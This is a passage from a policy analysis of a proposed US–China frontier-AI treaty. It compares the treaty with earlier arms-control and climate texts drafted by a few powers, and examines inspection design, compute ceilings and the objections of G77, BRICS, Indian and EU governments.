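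*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on chip use depend on how much of the total stock of chips inspectors can monitor. Washington and Beijing therefore have a practical reason to care whether other states accept the inspectors, because every state that stays out over this makes their own checks less reliable.

### Unequal inspection under the NPT

The NPT is unequal in a different way. Article III obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, although all of them later volunteered some civilian sites. West Germany and Japan, among others, feared that inspections would burden only their industries and expose commercial secrets. In December 1967 President Johnson tried to answer the complaint by offering to allow the same inspections at American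 nuclear plants, except those with direct national security significance.

The draft AI treaty is fairer than the IAEA system about who gets inspected, because its rules cover American and Chinese data centres, which hold most of the chips. Its choice of inspectors is less fair, because other countries would have to admit American and Chinese officials who act for their own governments and could each stop a data centre from operating. Japan never had to admit American and Soviet officials with that power over its nuclear plants. IAEA inspectors are international civil servants, and a government can object to particular individuals.

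### The case for a neutral inspectorate, and its costs

Baker and colleagues note that a government may find it easier to trust a neutral body not to steal its secrets or tamper with its equipment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical inspectorates as the strongest precedents for AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a multilateral body that would certify compliance through devices on the chips. Events such as a missed report or a pattern of computing that did not match the declared work would trigger closer scrutiny. If the treaty made those triggers automatic, neither founder could shield itself or an ally from it.

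The first drawback is the time it takes to set up inspections. Belfield notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency's founding. The chemical weapons inspectorate was much quicker, but it still took about four years, which is a long time in AI. Its staff prepared between the convention's signing and its entry into force, and began inspections within weeks of that date.

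International inspections could also expose secrets. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. AI labs have more to lose, since a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole product. International staff may also have divided loyalties. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

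Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make checks credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Inspectors might, for example, learn only whether a model had passed a test. But secure versions of these tools still need years of work. Until then, a neutral inspectorate would have to see more than many governments would like.

A neutral AI inspectorate would still need national intelligence. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on American and Chinese tips too, but it could investigate them before anyone acted on them.

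### Adding neutral inspectors after a two-power start

Argentina and Brazil show that two rivals can begin by checking each other and bring in a neutral body later. In 1991 they set up a joint agency in which Brazilians inspect Argentine nuclear sites and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones. That December they signed an agreement with the IAEA that let it inspect both countries. The agreement took effect in 1994. They had two advantages that Washington and Beijing would lack: the IAEA already existed, and neither country had nuclear weapons to protect.

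The drafters of the NPT could also rely on the IAEA, which was eleven years old when the treaty opened for signature. An AI inspectorate would have to start from nothing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes Robinson's 2025 proposal for immediate US–China negotiations to establish an initial agency under the UN by 2028. If an agency began preparing in January 2027 and took as long as the chemical inspectorate did, it would be ready in early 2031. Inspectors from the two powers may therefore be the only ones available for the first few years.

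Later parties should not count on the founders to replace those inspectors voluntarily. While Washington and Beijing still need other states to join, they have a reason to offer neutral inspections. Once those states have joined, the two would be giving up access to foreign labs for nothing in return, and either could refuse under the draft's amendment rule. Other states would do better to insist that the original text set a date after which the technical body's own staff would take over inspections outside the United States and China. The two powers could go on inspecting each other as they liked.

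Along with that date, the draft would need two changes. A government accused of hiding a site should have no vote on whether to inspect it, and the technical body should report its findings on the founders to every party. Washington and Beijing might resist both changes, but the first would also help them, since each would gain the right to have inspectors enter a suspect site in the other's territory.

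## How earlier texts drafted by a few powers fared with other states

Later parties can win such changes only if the founders are willing to reopen the agreed text. Past cases offer a rough test of whether founders will do so, and of the forecast by Scher and colleagues that nearly all other states would follow the United States and China into a treaty. In each of the five cases below, two to five powers wrote a text on a problem that concerned everyone.

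### What other states changed in the NPT

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) handled the American side of the NPT talks. Its declassified history, ACDA (2025), describes "an avalanche of amendments" after the superpowers submitted their identical drafts in August 1967. Few states asked to change the first two articles, which contain the core ban, and neither superpower wanted to reopen them. Other states concentrated on what they would get in return for accepting the ban.

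Mexico made the most important proposals that September. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) traces them through American documents. Mexico wanted the nuclear powers to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on a list of measures, including a ban on all nuclear tests and the elimination of stockpiles. The American negotiators preferred to mention disarmament only in the preamble. They also feared that the phrase about speed would let other states accuse the nuclear powers of failure at a later conference. Their Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, thought an article on disarmament would do no harm, since the two sides would be negotiating for many years anyway.

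The United States and the Soviet Union removed a list of disarmament measures and a phrase about speed from Mexico's proposed article for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also extended the duty to negotiate from the nuclear powers to every party. Sweden complained that this was weaker, and in March 1968 it secured the words "at an early date" and a specific mention of nuclear disarmament. The resulting Article VI sets no deadline.

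Other states also got part of what they wanted on technology. The draft already recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Mexico proposed giving the nuclear powers a "duty" to help others use it. Both superpowers rejected that word, but they agreed that all parties would "facilitate" exchanges and that those able to help would cooperate in doing so.

Moscow at first wanted a single conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five years after it took effect. Japan, Italy, Romania and Sweden pressed for regular conferences, and the day before the joint draft of March 1968, Moscow told the Americans that it agreed. Several governments also objected to a treaty of unlimited duration. The final text set a term of 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

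The drafters refused anything that would have limited their own arsenals or weakened the core ban. According to ACDA, they turned down requests from Burma, India and Romania for specific disarmament measures. They shelved a Swedish plan to phase in inspections of the nuclear powers' peaceful activities, and rejected a Brazilian proposal to let every state develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes.

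A French memorandum in the Wilson Center's digital archive called the concessions in the Non-Proliferation Treaty "more apparent than real". It said they gave delegations under intense American and Soviet pressure a pretext to vote yes. France had decided not to sign, so it had its own reasons to take this view. The criticism fits Article VI, which let the nuclear powers keep negotiating for decades, better than the 25-year term, which gave other states a real decision in 1995 about extending the treaty.

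### The vote of June 1968 and the slow growth in membership

The General Assembly's First Committee, on which every UN member sits, debated the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty from 26 April to 10 June 1968. Sudan would have preferred a treaty in which the nuclear powers accepted limits on their own weapons and promised not to use them against states that had none. But its delegate thought that seven more countries could build the bomb fairly soon, and warned that "if we delay its adoption, we may have nothing at all" (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 1576th Meeting*, 1968).

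The sponsors also softened the resolution so that it "commended" the treaty instead of endorsing it. In the Assembly's vote on 12 June, only Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and most doubters abstained. The UN General Assembly's *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) lists how each country voted in committee two days earlier. Of the 22 states that abstained there, 14 were African, and the others included India, Brazil, Argentina and France.

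Membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty grew slowly. Argentina and Brazil withheld their support in 1968 because the treaty banned peaceful nuclear explosions, according to Rodriguez's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968*. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The Acronym Institute counts 91 parties by 1975. Of the 191 states that have now joined, more than half did so after 1975. That total includes North Korea, whose withdrawal the United Nations does not recognise, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

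Like the NPT, an AI text would leave the states that drafted it ahead and offer other states technology in return. But most governments in 1968 gave up a weapon they were far from building, and many worried more about a neighbour building it than about forgoing it themselves. A low ceiling on training would require France or South Korea to give up a product that their companies already make.

### The radiological weapons proposal of 1979

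In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union gave the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva a joint proposal for the main elements of a treaty banning radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Other states had in a sense asked for the treaty, since the General Assembly had called for one a year earlier.

According to Zaleski's *New Types and Systems of WMD* (2011), delegations were ready to negotiate, but many tried to broaden the treaty. Some wanted it to cover every weapon that uses radiation, and others wanted commitments on nuclear disarmament. Sweden wanted to ban attacks on civilian nuclear plants, which can also release radioactive material. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in June 1981 made Sweden's proposal seem more urgent to some states, while others thought the proposal would prolong the talks.

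The two powers accepted some suggestions but thought others altered the content of their proposal. The committee dealt with radiological weapons and attacks on nuclear plants in separate groups, then together, then separately again. It had made no substantive progress by 1989, and no treaty followed.

An article from the European Leadership Network points out that several delegations gave the subject low priority because governments had kept their work on such weapons secret. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested and abandoned them by the late 1950s. Under the proposal, other states would therefore have banned something few of them feared and received little in return.

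The superpowers had also lost control of the forum. They had chaired the earlier Geneva committee together, but its successor had about 40 members, decided by consensus and changed its chair every month. Relations between the two countries collapsed when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, so the proposal might have failed in any forum.

A ban on superintelligence would have the same weakness if other governments considered the danger remote. They would probably use the negotiations to pursue issues they cared about more, such as military AI or access to chips. An AI treaty would also be hard to write because it would have to define systems that nobody has built yet.

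### The chemical weapons accord of 1990

Negotiators in Geneva had been working on a worldwide ban on chemical weapons for ten years when Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a bilateral accord in June 1990. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the largest stocks, agreed to stop production, cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002 and inspect each other's destruction sites.

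They also agreed to support a special rule in the worldwide treaty that would let each of them keep up to 500 tonnes until a conference decided that enough other states had joined. Many governments objected because the rule would have created a class of permitted owners, as the NPT did. Bush dropped the idea in May 1991 and promised that the United States would destroy its entire stock within ten years of the convention's entry into force.

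The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, requires every party to destroy all its chemical weapons, and 193 states have joined. Washington and Moscow never settled the inspection arrangements for their own accord, which never entered into force. The accord still helped the wider talks because it showed that the two largest owners were prepared to destroy most of their chemical weapons and let a rival watch.

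The two powers could influence the convention without drafting it because other states had already done much of the drafting. They could not do the same for AI today because no forum has a treaty text on frontier models. If one existed, the US and China could settle their hardest differences privately and leave the rest to the other negotiators.

### Copenhagen, 2009

Governments had spent two years preparing for the UN climate conference in Copenhagen. On its scheduled last day, 18 December 2009, President Barack Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on a short text among themselves. About two dozen other governments had worked on earlier versions, but the European Union was not present for the final negotiations. Obama announced the deal to reporters before most delegations had seen it.

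The conference debated the accord through the night. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan were among the states that objected, some to its weak limits on warming and others to the private bargaining behind it. Because the conference decides by consensus, a few states could block adoption. The conference only "took note" of the accord, which gave it no formal standing.

The 2009 Copenhagen Accord let each country choose its own emissions pledge. It promised poorer countries up to $30 billion for 2010–12 and set rich countries a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020. More than 140 states eventually associated themselves with it. The 2010 conference in Cancún adopted its main elements over Bolivia's objection. Rich countries first met the $100 billion goal in 2022, two years late, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

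Copenhagen is the only one of the five cases in which the United States and China presented a text to a conference that had to accept or reject it. It suggests that many governments will resent being handed a finished text even when they find its contents acceptable. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a ceiling on training, because the accord was not binding and states could join it without accepting any limit they had not chosen.

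### The climate announcement of 2014

Obama and Xi Jinping took a different approach in Beijing in November 2014, jointly announcing national climate targets without asking any other government to accept them or sign anything. The United States said it would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and China said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030.

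The 2014 US–China joint announcement on climate change removed a common excuse for inaction, that the two largest emitters would do nothing. It also said that countries' responsibilities would differ "in light of different national circumstances". This wording helped settle an old dispute between rich and poor countries over their obligations, and it is now in Article 2 of the Paris Agreement.

Nearly 200 governments negotiated the rest of the Paris Agreement, which they adopted in December 2015. Small island states won a reference to limiting warming to 1.5°C, a stricter goal than the 2°C in the Copenhagen Accord. American negotiators insisted on a late change from "shall" to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' emissions targets, so that Obama could join without Senate approval.

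The first of the two American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement took effect in November 2020, and no other state followed. But each party sets its own target, and global emissions were still rising ten years after the agreement was adopted.

The lists that Washington and Beijing published in September 2026 resemble the 2014 announcement more than the NPT drafts, except that they contain no targets. If the two governments each announced a safety test they would require, other countries could copy it, much as they made their own climate pledges. A ceiling on training would be harder to spread this way.

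### Comparing the five

| Text | Drafters | What other states could change | What they were offered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT drafts, 1967 | United States, Soviet Union | Much outside the core ban, over ten months | Peaceful technology, disarmament talks, regular reviews | Treaty in force in 1970; 191 states have joined |
| Radiological weapons proposal, 1979 | United States, Soviet Union | Some details, over ten years; the drafters resisted a wider scope | A ban on weapons that few states feared | No treaty |
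| Chemical weapons accord, 1990 | United States, Soviet Union | Nothing in the accord, but they negotiated the worldwide convention | Destruction of the two largest stocks | Accord never in force; 193 states have joined the convention |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa | Almost nothing after the final bargain | Climate finance and self-chosen pledges | Conference "took note"; main elements adopted a year later |
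| Climate announcement, 2014 | United States, China | Nothing in the announcement, but they negotiated the Paris Agreement | Action by the two largest emitters | Agreement in force in 2016; the United States has left twice |

So many states joined the two weapons treaties mainly because they wanted the central rule for their own protection. Other states had ten years to work on the radiological proposal and could amend it, but this did not make up for their lack of interest. At Copenhagen, by contrast, governments that were shut out of the drafting delayed a text whose main elements nearly all of them later accepted.

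States sometimes join a treaty they had no part in drafting. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom wrote a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They finished it in less than two weeks and gave no other state a chance to amend it, yet more than 100 states had signed by the end of the year. Most of those states had no tests to give up and did not want radioactive fallout. The right to amend probably matters more when a text burdens the states that did not write it, as a ceiling on training would burden any country that hoped to build large models.

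With other cases, the record would look much better than it does in the table. Washington and Moscow also submitted joint or identical drafts on seabed weapons in 1969, biological weapons in 1971 and hostile environmental modification, such as changing the weather, in 1975. All three became treaties. Including the NPT and the radiological proposal, four of these five drafts succeeded.

Five drafts are too few to establish a success rate. Even if each had only an even chance, at least four of the five would succeed about 19 per cent of the time (6/32). The drafts were also not independent, because the same two governments wrote them all within twelve years. Historians know much less about texts that two powers abandoned because they expected others to refuse, so the record of drafts that reached a conference probably overstates how often such drafts succeed.

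The texts that became treaties also differed widely in how many states joined them. The biological weapons treaty has almost as many parties as the NPT, while the environmental modification treaty has fewer than 80. Governments seem to have joined in large numbers only when they feared the weapon. Lack of fear is also the simplest explanation for the failure of the radiological weapons proposal.

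Scher and colleagues' forecast is therefore plausible if other governments come to fear superintelligence as they feared nuclear and chemical weapons. Even then, a limit on computation would probably be needed before membership became nearly universal. If other governments see frontier AI mainly as a source of income and power, the climate cases are a better guide. In those cases, the United States and China got wide agreement only on targets that each country set for itself.

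The superpowers' control of the forum may also explain the Soviet-era record. All four successful drafts went to a committee that the two superpowers chaired together, and the radiological proposal went to that committee's successor in the first year after they lost the chair. Washington and Beijing have no such committee for AI, so they would have to agree on where to submit their text as well as what it should say.

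## Why Global South governments object to a US–China condominium

Whichever forum Washington and Beijing chose for their text, most of the governments they asked to join would belong to the Group of 77 (G77), the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. It has grown to 134 members, just over two-thirds of the General Assembly. China is not a member but works closely with the bloc and issues joint statements with it as "the Group of 77 and China".

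Nobody has offered these governments a US–China treaty, so we have to infer their likely objections from what they say about AI governance in general.

### Who writes the rules

The Group of 77 (2026) raised the procedural objection in New York in May, at a meeting to prepare the UN's Global Dialogue on AI. It called any approach that sidelines multilateral processes or excludes most of the world's population "neither sustainable nor acceptable". At the Dialogue in July, it said AI governance would fail if only the countries with "the greatest technological capabilities" shaped it. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, agreed in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that decisions about AI governance cannot belong to "a handful of large economies alone".

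BRICS, a group of eleven emerging economies including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, makes the same demand about world politics generally. At the group's New Delhi summit in September 2026, leaders called for "greater and more meaningful participation and representation" of developing countries in global decisions, according to the English text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026).

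American officials have given these governments some reason to worry. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would put its own best practices and values on AI models and then "roll those out to the world", as quoted in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

Treaties bind only states that consent to them, but consent means less if refusing has serious consequences. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would by default deny AI chips to states that stay out, and its two founders could later change the rules for every state that had joined. The objection to a US–China condominium is much weaker against a text like the 1967 NPT draft, which other states could amend before deciding whether to join.

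The G77 does not object to binding rules as such. It said in May that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks". But it was referring to bias, surveillance and manipulation, which a ceiling on training would do little to address.

### Who ends up below the ceiling

A treaty could follow a fair procedure and still leave poorer countries permanently behind. In July 2025 the BRICS leaders' *Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* said that all countries, whatever their stage of development, "have the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". In January 2026 the Group of 77 asked for rules that would let developing countries build and scale up their own AI, and in May it said these countries must not remain "mere consumers".

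Roytburg reports that Pakistan applied this argument to safety measures in September, when it warned the UN Security Council against letting them become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read the warning as a criticism of American chip controls or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. A US–China treaty could invite the same charge against both countries.

A lower ceiling on training compute would hold other countries back for longer. Suppose the leaders keep a model that took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, about as much as xAI's Grok 4. If the treaty let newcomers train with up to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, a newcomer could match that model after about eighteen months. Under the draft treaty's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, it would need more than five and a half years, and it might never catch up because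 the draft also restricts research on better algorithms.

A high ceiling would instead narrow the leaders' advantage. Suppose a developing country's largest training run uses 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and grows threefold a year, while the leaders' largest uses 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> and grows fivefold. The leaders start 500 times ahead, and without a treaty they would be about 2,300 times ahead after three years. If a treaty held them at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, they would be about 19 times ahead. The distributive objection is therefore sound against a low ceiling that exempts existing models. For several years, a ceiling at the frontier would restrain only the leaders, so poorer countries would have good reason to want one.

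### Which problems come first

Both the G77 and the South Centre call AI "first and foremost" a development issue. In practice this means electricity, computing power, skills, money and language. Models learn mostly from text in a few languages, and the G77 fears that they will erode the others. The South Centre wants governments to treat national training data as a sovereign resource, and it wants a duty to share AI technology.

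BRICS leaders gave frontier AI one paragraph in their 2025 statement, less than they gave jobs. They asked for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence and warned of a few actors controlling it and making everyone else dependent, but did not mention losing control of the technology itself. Zhang (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, reports that the September declaration presented AI as an immense opportunity for growth. In October, delegates from BRICS parliaments again backed fair access for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

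The African Union's Continental AI Strategy for 2025–30, which member states endorsed in 2024, also puts development first. At an April 2025 summit in Kigali, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023 as a summit on AI safety. The summit declaration stressed "the affordability of and access to AI resources", according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). BRICS Business Magazine's *The Indian Initiative* (2026) says the organisers were responding to people tired of theoretical debate about existential risk. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding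 steps* (2026). The two powers have therefore endorsed the Global South's priorities without committing to act on them.

A government can want both cheap AI for its clinics and a limit on the largest models, but work on the limit competes with these priorities for officials' time. In April the Group of 77 asked for travel support so that developing countries could send representatives to the Global Dialogue, a two-day meeting. Years of talks about chip registers and training thresholds would strain the same small foreign ministries far more.

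### The disarmament promise

Governments that remember the NPT have reason to distrust a deal in which they give something up immediately and the great powers promise to act later. More than half a century after Article VI committed the treaty's parties to disarmament talks, all five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

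In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice to enforce the promise of nuclear disarmament. Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan accepted the court's general jurisdiction, and in 2016 the judges dismissed those three cases without ruling on disarmament. Neither the United States nor China accepts that jurisdiction, so a small state that accused either of breaking an AI treaty would face the same obstacle unless the treaty itself gave a court the power to decide.

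South Africa built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. One of its ambassadors, Xolisa Mabhongo, is president of the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons outright, according to its foreign ministry, DIRCO.

The nuclear record shows some good faith. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than 80 per cent since the mid-1980s, mostly through American and Soviet, later Russian, cuts. The G77, South Centre and BRICS statements on AI also do not mention the NPT. The BRICS leaders' New Delhi declaration, published by Xinhua as *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), contains only a general call to revive disarmament and arms control, in a passage on nuclear risk. The nuclear comparison would probably become prominent only if Washington and Beijing used the NPT to justify their own procedure.

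### India's refusal, then and now

India wanted a nuclear non-proliferation treaty but refused to sign the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1965 it had helped to win a General Assembly resolution that called for an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. In India's view, the NPT lacked this balance because it stopped new countries from getting the bomb but let the five that already had it keep building more. Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister in 1998, called the resulting system "nuclear apartheid". Another foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, described the NPT in 2007 as a "flawed treaty".

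India also had a security motive for staying out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear bomb two years later. Indian diplomats asked the other nuclear powers for protection and got no firm guarantee. A fairer treaty might therefore not have persuaded India to join.

But India has accepted strict rules when they applied equally to all parties. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, declared a stockpile in 1997 and finished destroying it under international inspection in 2009.

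India's language on AI partly resembles its position in the 1960s. Prime Minister Narendra Modi welcomed the 2025 BRICS statement and spoke of the Global South's hopes, according to PMIndia's *PM's statement during the BRICS session*. The summit declaration India sponsored in February includes respect for national sovereignty among its points, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). But in the 1960s India demanded that the leading powers limit themselves, while the February declaration sets out only voluntary principles, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). India now has an interest in the leading powers' growth, since Google alone has promised to invest $15 billion in an Indian data-centre hub.

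India would probably respond to the draft treaty by returning to its older argument. Its national AI programme offers local developers more than 38,000 AI chips. If a tenth of them were used for one training run and each matched an Nvidia H100, the run could pass the draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three days. Even a much smaller Indian training run would need written approval from a Chinese inspector. India's parliament seems very unlikely to accept that condition after Chinese and Indian soldiers fought a deadly battle on their border in 2020.

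India's nuclear history also shows that a large country can refuse to join a treaty and still be accommodated later. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, other countries restricted nuclear exports to it for decades. In 2008 they exempted it from the main restrictions without requiring it to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Although 34 years would be a very long time to wait for chips, an Indian official might conclude that other countries will eventually accommodate India on AI too.

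### Hosts, builders and buyers

Developing countries have different things to lose, even when they sign the same statements. Oxford researchers found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, so most G77 members had none.

| Position | Examples | What a US–China text could cost them | What they would probably want most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host large data centres | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia | Foreign inspections and fewer customers for large training runs | A secure supply of chips |
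| Build their own models | India, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | A ceiling on training, and permission from two competitors | Equal rules and room to grow |
| Mainly want access | Most of Africa and many small states elsewhere | Fewer new free models to download | Money, skills and cheap models in their own languages |

The United Arab Emirates belongs to the G77 and BRICS, both of which criticise the concentration of AI. It publishes its own models and is hosting a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, large enough for several hundred thousand advanced chips, but it depends on American export licences for those chips. If Washington asked it to join a treaty, the threat of losing the licences would probably influence it more than a G77 statement.

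Malaysia has shown how a host may respond to pressure. In July 2025, while Washington was worried about chips being smuggled to China, Malaysia began requiring 30 days' notice before anyone exported or trans-shipped advanced American AI chips. It did so without a treaty or a vote on American policy.

BRICS is divided on other subjects too. Backer's *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) notes that its foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement in May 2026 because of the war involving Iran. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026) reports that they did support more accessible AI resources in the document India issued as chair. Governments with such different interests can easily agree to ask for access, but a treaty that offered chips to some of them and required inspections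 of others would quickly divide them.

### What Beijing has offered them

China's main offer is free models. According to Fudan University's analysis, developers around the world increasingly prefer Chinese open models, which perform well at little or no cost, and Chinese software tools and cloud services may spread with them. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used the Chinese model DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions did.

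American companies still have far more users overall. Third World Network, a research and advocacy group based in Malaysia, cites a RAND analysis which found that American models received about 93 per cent of visits to the websites of major language models in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6 per cent. The true gap is probably smaller, because web visits don't count models that people download and run themselves, which is how many developers use Chinese ones.

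Beijing adds training and diplomatic attention. It has an AI cooperation centre for BRICS countries in Shanghai (CGTN, 2025). Its ambassador spoke on "Bridging AI Divides" at the Global Dialogue (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand came to its July AI conference (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched that week, is part of the same effort. Roytburg describes the pitch as sharing AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate it.

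A joint text with Washington would put much of this at risk. China would have to explain why it had privately drafted rules for the world after a statement by the G77 and China had called that approach unacceptable. If the text restricted the release of model weights, Chinese companies would have to stop publishing their best new models, which are the most useful part of the offer.

Restrictions on chips could cause even more resentment. Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026) report in *CEIAS Considers* that Xi left Washington in September without the looser technology controls he had wanted. If a treaty later eased the controls for China but denied chips to states that refused to join, Pakistan could fairly say that Beijing had ended the "denial of technology" for itself while helping to impose it on others.

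Beijing could limit the damage by insisting on a higher ceiling for training compute. The draft treaty would ban new models as large as DeepSeek-V3, while a ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would allow Chinese companies to keep training and publishing them. China could also show its partners a draft before signing it. BRICS would be a convenient place to do so, since China will chair the group and host its summit in 2027. Washington might object because this would let China present itself as the Global South's representative in the talks.

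### How much a refusal would hurt

In terms of computing power, most of these states could do the treaty little harm by staying out. Roughly 18 per cent of AI compute is outside the United States and China, and these states share it with Europe, Japan, South Korea and other rich economies. Even if a hundred governments without a large data centre refused to sign, they could not train a frontier model together.

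One well-equipped state could do much more damage. By Epoch AI's estimates, 1 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. Working together at the rate Scher and colleagues use, that many chips could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in a little over three weeks. A Gulf state might acquire such a cluster, but American companies would own or operate much of it, and Washington could order them to obey the treaty. The danger is greater where a local company owns the chips and can keep them running without foreign help.

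States with few chips could still weaken enforcement if they let smugglers use their ports or shell companies. If all 134 G77 members voted together, they could also pass or block almost any General Assembly resolution on the treaty. Blocking a resolution would not stop Washington and Beijing from applying the treaty to each other, but it would deny them the kind of endorsement that the NPT received in 1968. Opposition from a large part of the Assembly would also make it easier for any other government that wanted to refuse the treaty to do so.

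### What might win them over

G77 governments ask most often for technology and money. The bloc said in July that the Global Dialogue's success would depend on whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships.

The sums under discussion are small. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a global AI fund with a target of $3 billion. Divided equally among the G77's members, that would be about $22 million each, enough for some 700 H100s at 2025 prices, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. Africa's proposed fund is twenty times the size of Guterres's, for one continent. But even 700 chips could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling in a little over two weeks. If Washington and Beijing offered chips in exchange for support, they would have to either set a higher ceiling or send inspectors to the data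 centres they had helped to build.

Seats on the draft's Executive Council would answer the procedural objection, and India and Brazil would probably care about them more than the poorest states would. Brazil's President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva has called for AI governance that is "fair, inclusive, and equitable", as D'Auria reported for the website of Brazil's BRICS presidency. But each seat carries a veto, so the founders could not give out many without making the Council unworkable. They could offer seats without vetoes, but Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Roytburg. His administration may see even seats without vetoes as a step towards such a scheme.

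A binding duty on the United States and China features less in the AI statements than money does, but it is the offer that would best answer India's old complaint and the grievance over Article VI, provided that it took effect on the same day as everyone else's obligations. Neither country has offered to stop its own largest training runs first and let others verify it. If both did, they could ask other countries for restraint without relying on those countries' trust.

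### Harm that crosses borders

Supporters of a US–China treaty can reply that uncontrolled AI would harm poor countries too, perhaps more than rich ones. In 2022 Costa Rica's president declared a national emergency after criminals attacked the government's computers. AI that made such attacks cheaper would hurt states with few security specialists, and an engineered disease would spread fastest in countries with the weakest hospitals. Pakistan's foreign minister recognised the danger in September, telling the Security Council that the top priority was to "retain human judgment and control" over AI.

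The reply also uses the BRICS leaders' own fear that a few actors will control the most powerful AI as an argument against their objection. Without limits, a handful of American and Chinese companies will make most of the important decisions, and neither the G77 nor the UN will have a vote. A treaty drafted by two governments could therefore leave other countries less exposed than they are now, even if it is unfair.

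But a government that accepts all of this may still decline to join. If Washington and Beijing stopped building dangerous systems, Zambia would be safer whether or not it had signed, so signing would add almost nothing to its safety. The shared danger gives developing countries a good reason to want the two powers to limit themselves. To get those countries to accept inspections and a ceiling of their own, the two powers would have to offer them something they could not get by staying out.

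## Why the European Union would resist rules set by Washington and Beijing

The European Union, unlike most developing countries, already has binding rules on frontier models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in all 27 member states and covers American and Chinese companies that offer their models there. European governments would have to make a US–China treaty compatible with the Act, change the Act or stay out of the treaty.

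### The AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

The Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can perform many tasks) to keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model to firms that build on it, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the data used to train the model. Companies that release models under free and open-source licences are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose a "systemic risk".

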